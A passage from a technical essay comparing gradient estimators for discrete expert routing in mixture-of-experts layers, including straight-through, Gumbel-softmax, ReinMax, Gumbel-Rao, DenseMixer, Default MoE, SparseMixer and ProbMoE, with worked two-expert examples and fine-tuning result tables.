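They prove that the plain straight-through gradient has the same average as this expression once each difference $f(I_i)-f(I_j)$ is replaced with

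$$\nabla f(I_j)\cdot(I_i-I_j).$$

This is the forward Euler method from numerical analysis. It starts at the expert that ran, takes the slope of the loss there and follows a straight line to the other expert. The approximation is first-order, so it is exact for a linear loss but misses the curvature of any other. In the two-expert layer, the true jump is −0.2, but the line from expert 1 predicts −1.2 and the line from expert 2 predicts +0.8. Straight-through averages the two predictions with a weight of $p$ on the one from expert 2, so the average moves towards the wrong sign as expert 2, the better expert, runs more often.

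For a quadratic loss the outcome has a simple description. The slope $f'$ is then a linear function, so its average over draws equals its value at the average output:

$$p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[f'(D)] = 2p(1-p)(p-0.6).$$

The right-hand side is the derivative of $(p-0.6)^2$, the loss of the blended output. Straight-through therefore runs one expert at a time but trains the router as if the layer mixed both. The router settles at $p=0.6$, where the expected loss is 0.24 instead of the achievable 0.16. Below $p=0.6$, the straight-through gradient has the right sign but still the wrong size. At $d=-1$, it averages −0.130, more than three times the true −0.039.

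Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the most widely used variant, makes the hard choice with Gumbel noise and differentiates the Gumbel-softmax weights computed from the same noise. Each estimate is $f'(D)\,S(1-S)/\tau$, and at $p=0.8$ and $\tau=1$ the average is about +0.0363. Paulus and colleagues point out that nobody has shown straight-through estimators to be unbiased for the gradient of any loss at all. The plain version is an exception in the quadratic case above, but this does not extend to losses in general.

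The two-expert layer resembles a standard test problem, the loss $(z-C)^2$ with $z$ equal to 0 or 1 and $C$ very close to 0.5. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (2024) reports that Tucker and colleagues showed in 2017 that Gumbel estimators fail on this loss. In its own experiments, straight-through fails there too. The jump in the loss from $z=0$ to $z=1$ is $1-2C$, which is almost zero, while the slopes at those two points are close to −1 and +1. A small error in combining the slopes can therefore be larger than the jump itself.

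### ReinMax and the trapezoid rule

Liu, Dong and colleagues used their analysis to build a better estimator, ReinMax. It replaces each difference between losses with the average of the slopes at both ends:

$$f(I_i)-f(I_j) \approx \tfrac12\big(\nabla f(I_i)+\nabla f(I_j)\big)\cdot(I_i-I_j).$$

This is Heun's method, which is accurate to second order. In the two-expert layer, the predicted jump is $(-1.2+0.8)/2=-0.2$, which is exact, as it is for every quadratic loss.

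ReinMax needs the slopes at both ends only on average, so one forward and one backward pass per draw are enough. It computes the plain straight-through gradient twice from the same backward signal. The first time it uses probabilities moved halfway towards the expert that ran, $(\pi+D)/2$, and the second time it uses the original $\pi$. It then takes twice the first result minus half the second. At $p=0.8$, when expert 2 runs, the moved probability is 0.9 and the estimate is

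$$2\times0.8\times0.9\times0.1-\tfrac12\times0.128=0.08.$$

When expert 1 runs, the same steps give −0.48. Expert 2 runs on 80 per cent of draws, so the average is $0.064-0.096=-0.0320$, the true gradient.

The table compares the estimators at $p=0.8$ and $\tau=1$, with the standard deviation of a single estimate as the measure of scatter.

| Estimator | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
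| True gradient | −0.0320 | – |
| Straight-through | +0.0640 | 0.128 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | +0.0363 | 0.146 |
| Gumbel-softmax | +0.0093 | 0.060 |
| ReinMax | −0.0320 | 0.224 |

On average, three of the four estimators give a gradient in the wrong direction. ReinMax is right on average, but it is the noisiest. With a single draw, its typical error is 0.224, compared with 0.160 for straight-through. When four or more draws are averaged, ReinMax is more accurate, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove straight-through's bias.

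The exact match depends on the loss being quadratic. With the earlier loss $3y^2-2y^3$, whose slope is zero at both outputs, ReinMax, straight-through and straight-through Gumbel-softmax all estimate a gradient of zero on every draw.

*Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) gives a more geometric account, in which the jump in the loss between two experts is the area under the curve of the loss's slope. Straight-through approximates that area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end. ReinMax uses the trapezoid rule, which joins the slopes at the two ends with a straight line. Wang and Bui tried unequal weights on the two slopes, as other second-order methods would suggest, and got the best training results with weights close to one half each.

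Simpson's rule, which adds the slope at the midpoint, would also be exact for $3y^2-2y^3$. But the midpoint is an equal blend of two experts' outputs, which a layer running one expert never produces. Cubic splines avoid the midpoint but require second derivatives of the loss. Wang and Bui conclude that the trapezoid rule is in some sense the best practical choice when only the two end slopes are available.

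Liu, Dong and colleagues tested ReinMax on a larger problem similar to the two-expert layer, with 128 binary variables. The loss is the average of $|X_i-0.45|^q$, where each $X_i$ is 0 or 1 and $q$ is 1.5, 2 or 3. ReinMax came close to the best possible loss for all three values of $q$, while straight-through did badly each time. The trapezoid rule is exact only for $q=2$, where the loss is quadratic. For $q=3$ it gives a jump of 0.150 instead of the true 0.075, and for $q=1.5$ it gives 0.053 instead of 0.106. ReinMax was therefore biased by a factor of two in both cases, but it had the right sign, which is enough to reach the optimum on a problem this simple. A near-optimal loss is thus weak evidence that an estimator has little bias.

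### What a lower temperature changes

The usual advice for Gumbel estimators is to lower $\tau$, accepting more variance in exchange for less bias. In the two-expert layer at $p=0.8$, where the true gradient is −0.032, the exchange looks like this:

| Temperature | Gumbel-softmax average | Straight-through Gumbel-softmax average | Standard deviation of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.009 | +0.036 | 0.15 |
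| 0.5 | +0.003 | +0.020 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | −0.023 | −0.019 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | −0.031 | −0.031 | 1.66 |

As $\tau$ falls, both averages change sign somewhere between 0.5 and 0.1 and then approach the true value, while the scatter grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. The derivative of the relaxed choice is large only when the two noisy logits are nearly tied, and the width of that region is proportional to $\tau$. At $\tau=0.01$, only about 1.3 per cent of draws have noisy logits within 0.04 of each other. Almost all of the signal comes from these draws, whose estimates can reach +20 or −30, while nearly all the other estimates are close to zero. It would take about 2,700 draws to reduce the standard error to the size of the true gradient.

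In straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the temperature $\tau$ affects only the backward pass, as *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) notes. That paper used a small network to learn $\tau$, to avoid a long search for a good value. In plain Gumbel-softmax, $\tau$ also changes the output passed to the rest of the network. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* cites a warning by Andriyash and colleagues that results with Gumbel-softmax depend heavily on tuning $\tau$, and that other methods can match the apparent gain by adding a simple reward for spread-out probabilities.

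Lowering $\tau$ does not help plain straight-through in the same way, because its backward pass has no noise. With two experts, the temperature multiplies every estimate by the same positive number, so at $p=0.8$ the average has the wrong sign at every temperature. Liu, Dong and colleagues' temperature searches on image models are consistent with this difference. The best temperatures were between 0.3 and 0.7 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax, but between 1.3 and 1.5 for plain straight-through and ReinMax. For those two methods, a higher temperature makes the gradient steadier but somewhat less accurate.

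### The limit of zero temperature

As the table suggests, the bias of straight-through Gumbel-softmax vanishes in the two-expert layer at $p=0.8$ as the temperature $\tau$ goes to zero. This contradicts a lemma by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, a paper on fast image generators. The lemma holds that the bias does not vanish if the likeliest option has a probability below 1 and the loss has a nonzero slope at that option. The layer meets both conditions, since expert 2 is the likelier option and $f'(1)=0.8$, and it also meets the lemma's smoothness assumptions.

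The limit can be worked out directly. As $\tau$ shrinks, the derivative of the relaxed choice turns into a narrow spike at the tie, with half of its area on the side where expert 1 wins and half on the side where expert 2 wins. The estimator multiplies the first half by $f'(0)$ and the second half by $f'(1)$, so its average tends to

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{f'(0)+f'(1)}{2}.$$

This is the trapezoid rule again, so straight-through Gumbel-softmax at very low temperature has the same average gradient as ReinMax. The argument extends to any number of experts, because a tie for first place between experts $i$ and $k$ has density $\pi_i\pi_k$ and three-way ties are negligible. For a quadratic loss, the low-temperature limit equals the true gradient. For the loss $3y^2-2y^3$, the limit is zero at every $p$, while the true gradient at $p=0.8$ is 0.16, so the limit misses the entire gradient.

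In the lemma's proof, Zhu and colleagues wrongly infer that because the soft choice always stays some distance from the hard one, the average gap between them cannot shrink to zero. Both choices use the same Gumbel noise, and the soft one approaches the hard one as $\tau$ falls. In the two-expert layer, the average gap is about 0.022 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.002 at $\tau=0.01$. Their inequality still allows a persistent bias, because it multiplies the gap by a constant that grows as $1/\tau$. Whether a bias remains depends on the shape of the loss between the experts. A language model's loss is not a quadratic function of one layer's output, so some bias will usually remain, as the lemma states, but not for the reason given in its proof.

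Gumbel-softmax without the straight-through step behaves better in this limit. Near a tie, its soft output passes through every value between 0 and 1, so it averages the slope over that whole range and recovers the jump $f(1)-f(0)$ for any smooth loss. However, the layer must run all the experts, and the variance grows without bound.

Zhu and colleagues recommend a deterministic blend weighted by the softmax probabilities, which they call a soft embedding. It has no sampling variance, and they prove that its loss gets close to the true expected loss when one option has nearly all the probability. In the two-expert layer, however, the blend's gradient is +0.0640, the same as plain straight-through's. As $p$ approaches 1, the two losses converge and both gradients shrink to zero, but the ratio of the blend's gradient to the true one approaches −4, so the gradients can have opposite signs even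 when the losses are close. The blend worked well in Zhu and colleagues' image generators, which are a different setting.

### Removing the noise that does not affect the choice

Many values of the Gumbel noise lead to the same choice of expert, and so to the same forward pass and loss, but they give different straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradients. These differences add needless variance. Paulus and colleagues remove it by averaging the gradient over all noise values that lead to the chosen expert. Statisticians call this averaging Rao-Blackwellisation, and the resulting estimator is Gumbel-Rao.

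Averaging in this way leaves the estimator's mean, and therefore its bias, unchanged, and never increases its variance or mean squared error. At $p=0.8$ and $\tau=1$, Gumbel-Rao still averages +0.0363, which has the wrong sign, while the standard deviation falls from 0.146 to 0.129. The standard deviation falls much more at low temperature, from 1.66 to 0.22 at $\tau=0.01$. Gumbel-Rao thus reduces bias only indirectly, by making low temperatures usable.

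There is no simple formula for the average in most cases, so Paulus and colleagues approximate it with $K$ fresh samples of the noise. The race from the start of this section shows how to draw them. First draw the winner's arrival time, which is exponential with rate $Z$ whichever expert won. Then give each other expert $j$ an additional exponential wait of rate $e^{r_j}$, and take minus the logarithm of every arrival time to get the noisy logits. None of this requires another evaluation of the loss. For an average over $B$ independent draws, the variance is

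$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{K}+V_{\text{choice}}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{choice}}$ comes from which expert ran and $V_{\text{noise}}$ from the rest of the noise. In the two-expert layer at $\tau=0.1$, the two parts are about 0.045 and 0.227. Ten samples bring the standard deviation for one draw from 0.52 down to 0.26, and no number of samples can bring it below 0.21. A large $B$ shrinks both parts anyway, so Paulus and colleagues expected, and found, the clearest gains with small batches.

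The mean of the Gumbel-Rao gradient depends on whether the derivative also runs through the formula that generates the conditional noise. Paulus and colleagues say it should, but the public implementations, which Wang and Bui followed, treat that noise as fixed. The definition of Gumbel-Rao as an average of straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradients supports the implementations, since those gradients treat the noise as fixed too.

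As $\tau$ goes to zero, Gumbel-Rao with an exact average becomes ReinMax, both for individual draws and on average. If expert 2 runs, half of the spike at the tie contributes $\tfrac12(1-p)f'(1)=0.08$. If expert 1 runs, the other half contributes $\tfrac12\,p\,f'(0)=-0.48$. These are ReinMax's two values. With more experts, the same calculation gives ReinMax's general formula. ReinMax can therefore be seen as a way to reach zero temperature without the exploding variance and without Gumbel samples in the backward pass.

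Lower variance at the same mean has not always led to better training. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and then reconstruct it, using codes made of discrete choices. They tuned the temperature and learning rate for each method. With eight choices among 64 options each, straight-through Gumbel-softmax reached a lower training loss (104.0) than Gumbel-Rao (112.3). The theorem concerns the error of a single gradient at given parameters and temperature, which doesn't determine the result of a whole training run.

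### The variance of ReinMax and two attempts to reduce it

Wang and Bui measured how much ReinMax's gradient estimates vary in a small autoencoder that makes four choices, each among eight options. After 50 epochs of training, they drew 1,024 samples for a fixed batch of images. At a temperature of 1.3, the standard deviation was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for straight-through, so the variance of ReinMax was about seven times as high. In the two-expert layer, it is about three times as high.

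They traced the excess to the moved probabilities $(\pi+D)/2$, which change with every draw. Using the most likely option in this formula instead of the sampled one lowered the standard deviation to 2.873, but made the bias too large for the estimator to work in practice. They then designed two alternatives that reduce the variance without adding as much bias.

ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisier of ReinMax's two straight-through terms with a Gumbel-Rao estimate at the same moved probabilities. Wang and Bui reason that the original term and its replacement approximate the same gradient, so the average should not change much. ReinMax-CV keeps the noisy term and adds a control variate, a random quantity correlated with that term whose average is known or easy to estimate. Subtracting the control variate cancels some of the noise, and adding back its average leaves the mean unchanged. ReinMax-CV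 uses a straight-through Gumbel-softmax gradient as the control variate and estimates its average with Gumbel-Rao.

Wang and Bui could compute the exact gradient in the same small autoencoder. There, ReinMax had the least bias and the most variance, ReinMax-Rao had the most bias and the least variance, and ReinMax-CV fell between them on both. In theory, ReinMax-CV should have had the same bias as ReinMax. Wang and Bui attribute the difference to treating the conditional noise as fixed, but that treatment agrees with the definition of Gumbel-Rao, so the cause may lie elsewhere.

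Wang and Bui trained autoencoders of six sizes. ReinMax-CV reached a slightly lower training loss than ReinMax in four of them, and ReinMax-Rao did so in two. These are the training losses for three of the sizes, where lower is better:

| Estimator | 4 choices of 8 | 24 choices of 4 | 8 choices of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 136.40 | 112.21 | 113.97 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 127.59 | 101.49 | 103.87 |
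| ReinMax | 125.08 | 99.88 | 101.09 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 125.31 | 100.41 | 100.24 |
| ReinMax-CV | 124.94 | 100.19 | 100.66 |

ReinMax-Rao did best in the two sizes with the most options per choice, 16 and 64. Wang and Bui infer that low variance matters more than low bias as problems grow, which would favour ReinMax-Rao for routers with hundreds of experts. The evidence is weak because the gain over ReinMax with 64 options is under 1 per cent and all the models are small image autoencoders. Switching from plain straight-through to ReinMax gives a much larger gain, between 8 and 11 per cent in these three sizes. Both new estimators take about three times as long as the others because they sample noise repeatedly.

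None of these estimators suits a sparse expert layer without modification. The derivative of the loss with respect to expert $k$'s entry in the choice vector is the dot product of $\partial L/\partial y$ and that expert's output $E_k(x)$. Straight-through, its Gumbel version and ReinMax all use this derivative for every expert, so the layer has to run even the experts it did not select. Liu, Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for ReinMax and point to SparseMixer, which avoids it by comparing the chosen expert with an output of zero.

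## Choosing a straight-through estimator for expert layers

In a layer with gate weights, a full straight-through gradient contains the product

$$a_i = \left\langle \frac{\partial L}{\partial y},\, E_i(x) \right\rangle$$

for every expert $i$. This number predicts how the loss would respond to a little more of expert $i$'s output. Running every expert to obtain these numbers would multiply the work of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's routed experts by 64. Developers either pay that cost during training, replace the missing outputs with averages from other tokens, or use an estimator that needs only the experts that ran.

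### Running every expert during training

*Dense Training, Sparse Inference* (2024) describes an early version, which runs all the experts during training and only a few afterwards. The router gets a complete gradient, but it is the gradient of the loss computed on all the experts' blended output, and using only a few experts changes that output. The method therefore adds a penalty that keeps the overall load even across experts while concentrating each token's probability on a few of them.

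Yao, Cui and colleagues (2025) designed DenseMixer for fine-tuning existing models. It also runs every expert, but the layer's output still contains only the top $k$, and the other outputs serve only to compute the router's gradient. Let $T_i$ be 1 for a selected expert and 0 for the rest. Expert $i$ contributes $\pi_i T_i E_i(x)$ to the output, and the product rule splits the change in its weight into $T_i\,\partial\pi_i + \pi_i\,\partial T_i$. Conventional training sets the second part to zero. DenseMixer replaces $\partial T_i$ with $\partial \pi_i$, which gives

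$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} (T_i + \pi_i)\, a_i\, \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial r_j}.$$

In the four-expert layer with two experts selected, the multipliers $T_i + \pi_i$ are 1.54, 1.33, 0.10 and 0.03, compared with 1, 1, 0 and 0 in conventional training. Zhao and colleagues print a different formula for DenseMixer, with a multiplier of 1 for every expert and an additional $a_j$ in the gradient of each selected logit. Anyone reproducing their comparison should check which formula the code uses.

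*DenseMixer* reports using 1.46 times the compute of conventional training on Qwen3-30B, which normally runs eight of 128 experts. The backward pass needs no extra compute because unselected experts get no updates. The forward pass runs all 128 experts but needs only 2.37 times as much compute. If all experts use the same amount, the eight selected ones account for only about 9 per cent of the ordinary forward pass. In a model that spent all its compute on experts, DenseMixer would need about six times the compute of conventional training. Measured training times rose by 9 to 17 per cent on the smaller Qwen1.5-MoE and by about 30 per cent on Qwen3-30B. Zhao and colleagues found that DenseMixer also needs substantially more GPU memory.

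Even with every output available, the gradient is a first-order approximation. Suppose expert 2 in the two-expert layer outputs 3 instead of 1, and its gate weight is just under one half. The layer uses expert 1 and has a loss of 0.36. Switching to expert 2 would give an output of 1.5 and raise the loss to 0.81. But the loss initially falls as the output rises from 0, so DenseMixer raises expert 2's logit. Once expert 2 is selected, the output overshoots the target and the gradient lowers the logit again. The router therefore stays near the tie when it should settle on expert 1.

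DenseMixer brings moderate gains. On Qwen3-30B, it raised the average over nine mathematics, science and coding benchmarks by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the generation settings. In one setting, though, the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 63.7 to 62.7. On OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model, the average over seven tasks rose from 35.4 to 38.4. A variant that ran all the experts but kept the conventional gradient scored 36.1. If that variant returned the ordinary top-k output, it was mathematically the same as conventional training, and its gain of 0.7 points gives an idea of the noise between runs.

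DenseMixer's measured gain also depends on the baseline. On Qwen1.5-MoE, DenseMixer averaged 46.0, compared with 43.8 for conventional training and 44.6 with the router frozen, so training the router with the conventional gradient was slightly worse than freezing it.

### Replacing missing outputs with a running average

Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid the extra forward pass. Their method, Default MoE, keeps one vector $\hat E_i$ per expert, a running average of the expert's outputs:

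$$\hat E_i \leftarrow \beta \hat E_i + (1-\beta)\,\overline{E_i(x)},$$

where the bar denotes the mean over the tokens that ran expert $i$ in the current step, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the average changes. This default vector stands in for the expert whenever the router leaves it out. The substitution affects the forward pass as well, so the four-expert layer outputs

$$y = 0.54\,E_1(x) + 0.33\,E_2(x) + 0.10\,\hat E_3 + 0.03\,\hat E_4.$$

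The default vectors have to stay in the finished model because removing them would change its output. They take little memory, and Panda and colleagues report no significant slowdown.

With the averages held fixed, backpropagation gives the exact derivative of this modified loss for any token not on a tie. When a token crosses a tie, the layer switches one expert from its average to its real output and the other from its real output to its average. The layer's output still jumps, but by less than in an ordinary layer if the averages are accurate. As in conventional training, the gradient omits the effect of these jumps on the average loss.

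Panda and colleagues argue that the substitution corrects the gradient error because $E_i(x) - \mathbb{E}[E_i(x)]$ averages to zero. But in the gradient, each difference is multiplied by factors that also depend on the token, and the product need not average to zero. The running average also covers only tokens routed to the expert, while the estimate is needed for the other tokens. Suppose expert 2 outputs 1 on the tokens it receives but would output −1 on the others. Its default vector is then 1. With a target of 0.6, training raises expert 2's probability on the other tokens, where running it would make the output worse.

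Panda and colleagues trained models with about two billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. With eight experts and one active, Default MoE raised the average benchmark score from 46.9 to 47.9. With 32 smaller experts and four active, which is closer to current designs, the score rose from 49.4 to 49.5, a gain well within the stated error of 0.4. Default MoE also needed 9 per cent fewer tokens to reach a given perplexity and remained stable at a learning rate that was too high for the conventional model. The evidence that Default MoE makes training faster and more stable is clearer than the evidence that it produces a better final model.

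### SparseMixer and the zero baseline

SparseMixer, by Liu and colleagues, needs only the expert that ran. Let $v_i = \pi_i E_i(x)$ be the scaled output of expert $i$ and $L(v)$ the loss when the layer outputs $v$. For a layer that runs one expert, the selection term is $\sum_i L(v_i)\,\partial\pi_i/\partial r_j$. The probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero, and subtracting a constant from every loss changes nothing. SparseMixer subtracts $L(0)$, the loss if the layer output nothing:

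$$\sum_i \big[L(v_i) - L(0)\big]\,\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial r_j}.$$

Each bracket now involves a single expert, whereas the straight-through estimators compare experts with one another. The layer still cannot measure $L(0)$ in the same pass, so it estimates the difference from a slope. The Euler rule uses the slope at the full output, and the midpoint rule uses the slope at half the output:

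$$L(v_i) - L(0) \approx \langle \nabla L(v_i),\, v_i \rangle \qquad \text{or} \qquad \langle \nabla L(v_i/2),\, v_i \rangle.$$

Because $v_i$ contains the factor $\pi_i$, the resulting sum is an average over random draws of one expert. Under the Euler rule, this average equals the weighting term, so the first-order version of SparseMixer is the conventional gradient of a layer that samples its expert. Any improvement must come from the midpoint rule.

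In the two-expert layer with a gate weight, take $p = 0.8$. Expert 1 outputs zero, so its bracket is zero. For expert 2, the loss falls from 0.36 at an output of 0 to 0.04 at an output of 0.8, a change of −0.32. Multiplying by $p(1-p) = 0.16$ gives the true selection term, −0.0512. The Euler rule uses the slope at 0.8, which is +0.4, so it gives a change of +0.32 and a selection term of +0.0512, which has the wrong sign. The midpoint rule uses the slope at 0.4, which is −0.4, and gives the correct −0.0512 because it is exact for every quadratic loss.

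However, the midpoint rule requires the layer to return half its normal output during training. The experts and later layers would then learn from halved outputs, while the finished model uses full ones. Inference always runs the top-scoring expert, so Liu and colleagues return the full output and use the Euler rule when the router draws that expert. They use the midpoint rule for all other draws. At $p = 0.8$ expert 2 is the top scorer, so SparseMixer still gives +0.0512. At $d = -1$ expert 2 is the lower scorer, and SparseMixer's estimate is exact. The method therefore corrects the gradient only for experts that are not the top scorer. Using the midpoint rule on every draw trained worse than this compromise in all of Liu and colleagues' translation runs, and was unstable with two experts.

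Liu and colleagues trained English-to-German translation models from scratch and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. With two experts, SparseMixer raised the score of a Switch Transformer from 28.17 to 28.72, while a model without experts scored 28.33. Scores fell as the number of experts grew, and with sixteen they were 27.81 for the Switch Transformer and 28.08 with SparseMixer. Each update took the same time with either method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient estimator, because the SparseMixer models also used a different sampling rule and a learned scale on each layer's output.

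### SparseMixer-v2 and the GRIN experiment

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GRIN*, extended the method to a language model that runs two of 16 experts per token. SparseMixer-v2 replaces the midpoint rule with a third-order one:

$$L(v_i)-L(0) \approx \tfrac14\langle\nabla L(v_i), v_i\rangle + \tfrac34\langle\nabla L(v_i/3), v_i\rangle.$$

The layer returns its full output on a quarter of the draws and a third of its output on the rest, to obtain both slopes on average. This rule is exact for cubic losses, including $3y^2 - 2y^3$, on which ReinMax fails. The top-scoring expert again keeps its full output and uses the Euler rule.

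Liu, Wang and colleagues compared SparseMixer-v2 with GShard, a conventional top-k method, by training two models with 16 experts each on 2.5 trillion tokens. GShard was ahead for the first 0.5 trillion tokens, but SparseMixer-v2 later overtook it, so a short trial could have led to the wrong choice. The researchers suspect that random sampling slows early training.

The better gradient may not explain why SparseMixer-v2 won, because the method also changes the gate weights. It draws experts one at a time from a softmax that excludes low-scoring experts, and uses those probabilities as gate weights both during and after training. With the four-expert logits and the cutoff of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used for SparseMixer, expert 1 is the only candidate in the first draw and expert 2 is the only one in the second, so both have a gate weight of 1 instead of 0.54 and 0.33. When Liu, Wang and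 colleagues kept the new sampling and gradient estimation but restored the ordinary gate weights, the model performed almost identically to GShard. They suggest that the gradients through the gate weights may have overshadowed the routing gradients.

They also disclose an error in their derivation. The version they used treats the gate weight as a constant in the objective, so it estimates the selection term and omits the weighting term, the reverse of conventional training. A corrected version performed about the same over 2.5 trillion tokens. This is not very surprising, because for the top-scoring expert, the Euler estimate of the selection term equals the weighting term. When that expert is drawn, the two versions therefore differ only by a factor of two, which the corrected version's softmax temperature of 2 cancels.

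SparseMixer-v2 samples a token's experts one after another. According to *DenseMixer*, such sampling methods become computationally challenging when a layer runs eight or more experts per token, as in many recent models.

### Sampling whole sets of experts

ProbMoE, by Zhao and colleagues, draws all $k$ experts as a set. It uses the independent selection probabilities $q_i = 1/(1+e^{-r_i})$ introduced earlier, and a small table saves it from listing every possible set of $k$. Let $A(i,c)$ be the probability that exactly $c$ of the first $i$ experts are selected. Then

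$$A(i,c) = q_i\,A(i-1,c-1) + (1-q_i)\,A(i-1,c).$$

The table has about $Nk$ entries. Working backwards through it produces an exact random draw of a set and gives each expert's marginal $m_i$, the probability that the set contains expert $i$. With $k = 2$, the marginals in the four-expert layer are 0.85, 0.76, 0.31 and 0.09, which sum to two apart from rounding.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if the draw includes expert $i$ and 0 otherwise. The layer's output uses the weight $z_i\pi_i$, and the backward pass substitutes $m_i$ for $z_i$ when it differentiates the selection:

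$$\partial w_i = z_i\,\partial\pi_i + \pi_i\,\partial m_i.$$

The marginals respond smoothly to every logit, so this is a straight-through estimator for sets. Applied in full, it would still need $E_i(x)$ for every expert, because the second part is nonzero even when $z_i = 0$. Zhao and colleagues' gradient formula does sum over all $N$ experts, but their algorithms keep only the weights of the experts that ran. The gradient is then

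$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i\left(\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial r_j} + \pi_i\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial r_j}\right).$$

This restriction keeps the layer sparse but adds a bias that exact marginals do not remove. As in conventional training, an expert's output affects the gradient for its own logit only when a draw includes that expert. Expert 4's output therefore contributes to the selection part of the gradient on only 9 per cent of draws, compared with 85 per cent for expert 1. Dividing each expert's selection part by $m_i$ would compensate for this difference but increase variance, and the published algorithms don't do it.

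One of the algorithms treats $\log(1-q_i)$ as a constant, which gives the correct marginals. But if the backward pass also holds it constant, every derivative $\partial m_i/\partial r_j$ is multiplied by $1-q_j$, which is 0.12 for expert 1's logit and 0.73 for expert 4's.

ProbMoE's optimised version trains almost as fast as conventional fine-tuning and needs about the same memory. After training, the router picks the top $k$ experts as usual, so the layer's training objective still differs from the one it runs under.

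*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that uses a simpler straight-through gradient. The forward pass keeps ordinary top-k routing with renormalised gate weights, but the backward pass differentiates a softmax over all the experts, without renormalisation. Every logit can then receive a gradient, whereas with renormalised weights the logits of unselected experts would receive none. The gradient still contains no information about what an unselected expert would have output.

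### The methods in the two-expert layer

The table compares each method's average gradient with respect to $d$, including the weighting term, for the gated two-expert layer. The values are for a Default MoE that has already learned expert 2's output and a ProbMoE that uses exact derivatives of the marginals.

| Method | $d=-1$ ($p=0.27$) | $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient, sampled objective | −0.084 | 0 |
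| True gradient, deterministic objective | 0 | +0.064 |
| Conventional, sampled expert | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| DenseMixer | −0.063 | +0.115 |
| Default MoE | −0.130 | +0.064 |
| SparseMixer | −0.084 | +0.102 |
| ProbMoE | −0.044 | +0.092 |

At $d=-1$, where conventional deterministic training gets stuck, all five methods in the lower part of the table move the router towards expert 2. DenseMixer and Default MoE do so without sampling because, even when the layer selects expert 1, DenseMixer uses expert 2's output and Default MoE uses an average of expert 2's outputs.

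The sampled objective is at its minimum at $p=0.8$, but all five estimators push $p$ down from there. They all settle at $p=0.6$, the best value for a deterministic layer, so we can't tell from the final loss which estimator was closest to the true sampled gradient. In a layer where both experts produce useful outputs, the choice of estimator may affect the final loss.

### Fine-tuning results

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects four of 60 routed experts per token. They took the baseline results from the DenseMixer developers' code repository. The comparison includes ReMoE, which replaces top-k selection with a continuous function. Higher scores are better.

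| Method | School mathematics (GSM) | Law | Translation | Code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.7 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 28.3 |
| Frozen router | 53.4 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Conventional | 53.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| DenseMixer | 55.0 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 34.0 | 41.0 |
| Default MoE | 51.0 | 31.2 | 24.0 | 33.2 | 38.4 |
| ReMoE | 46.3 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
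| SparseMixer | 1.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| ProbMoE | 53.3 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 35.0 | 44.4 |

ProbMoE has the best scores for law, translation and summaries, but each of those tests has only 100 examples and is scored by a language model. On the mathematics test, which has 1,319 problems, it ties with conventional training. Some ProbMoE runs also trained for more epochs, up to eight, because random routing converged more slowly.

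On OLMoE, ProbMoE scored 50.2 on GSM, compared with 47.0 for DenseMixer and 45.9 for conventional training. But *DenseMixer* reports 49.0 for its own method on GSM, and higher scores than ProbMoE's on translation (32.6 against 31.6) and summarization (40.6 against 39.3). The ranking of the two methods on OLMoE therefore depends on which paper's DenseMixer results one uses.

Zhao and colleagues also tested which part of ProbMoE matters. Using OLMoE on GSM with three random seeds, they paired each of two ways of choosing experts, sampling and top-k, with each of two gradients, one based on marginals and one from DenseMixer. ProbMoE, which combines sampling with the marginal gradient, averaged 50.2, while sampling with DenseMixer's gradient averaged 46.6. Both top-k combinations also did clearly worse than ProbMoE. At least on this one task, the gain comes from using sampling and the marginal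 gradient together, and neither explains it alone.

A variant of ProbMoE also sets the number of experts for each token. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it used 75 per cent as many experts on average as the fixed-size version. It scored 3.2 points higher on translation but 4.3 points lower on GSM.

The model scored 38.7 on GSM before any fine-tuning, but only 1.3 after fine-tuning with SparseMixer. An inaccurate router gradient alone is unlikely to explain this drop, because the model did well with a frozen router. A mismatch between the method and the pretrained model is more likely. Liu and colleagues designed SparseMixer for training from scratch, and Zhao and colleagues group it with Default MoE and ReMoE as pretraining methods. The original version also runs one expert per token, so using it on Qwen1.5-MoE requires extending it to four.

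Such an extension changes the outputs that the pretrained layers receive. SparseMixer shrinks the outputs of lower-scoring experts during training, and its masked softmax can inflate gate weights. In the four-expert example, the masked weights add up to 2 instead of 0.87. Changes like these in all 24 layers could severely damage the model before the gradient has any effect. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the 1.3 result, since Liyuan Liu, the first author of SparseMixer, also worked on DenseMixer. Measuring the model's score with SparseMixer's forward pass before any fine-tuning would directly test whether the forward pass is responsible. Without that test, the 1.3 result is weak evidence about SparseMixer's gradient or its value in pretraining.

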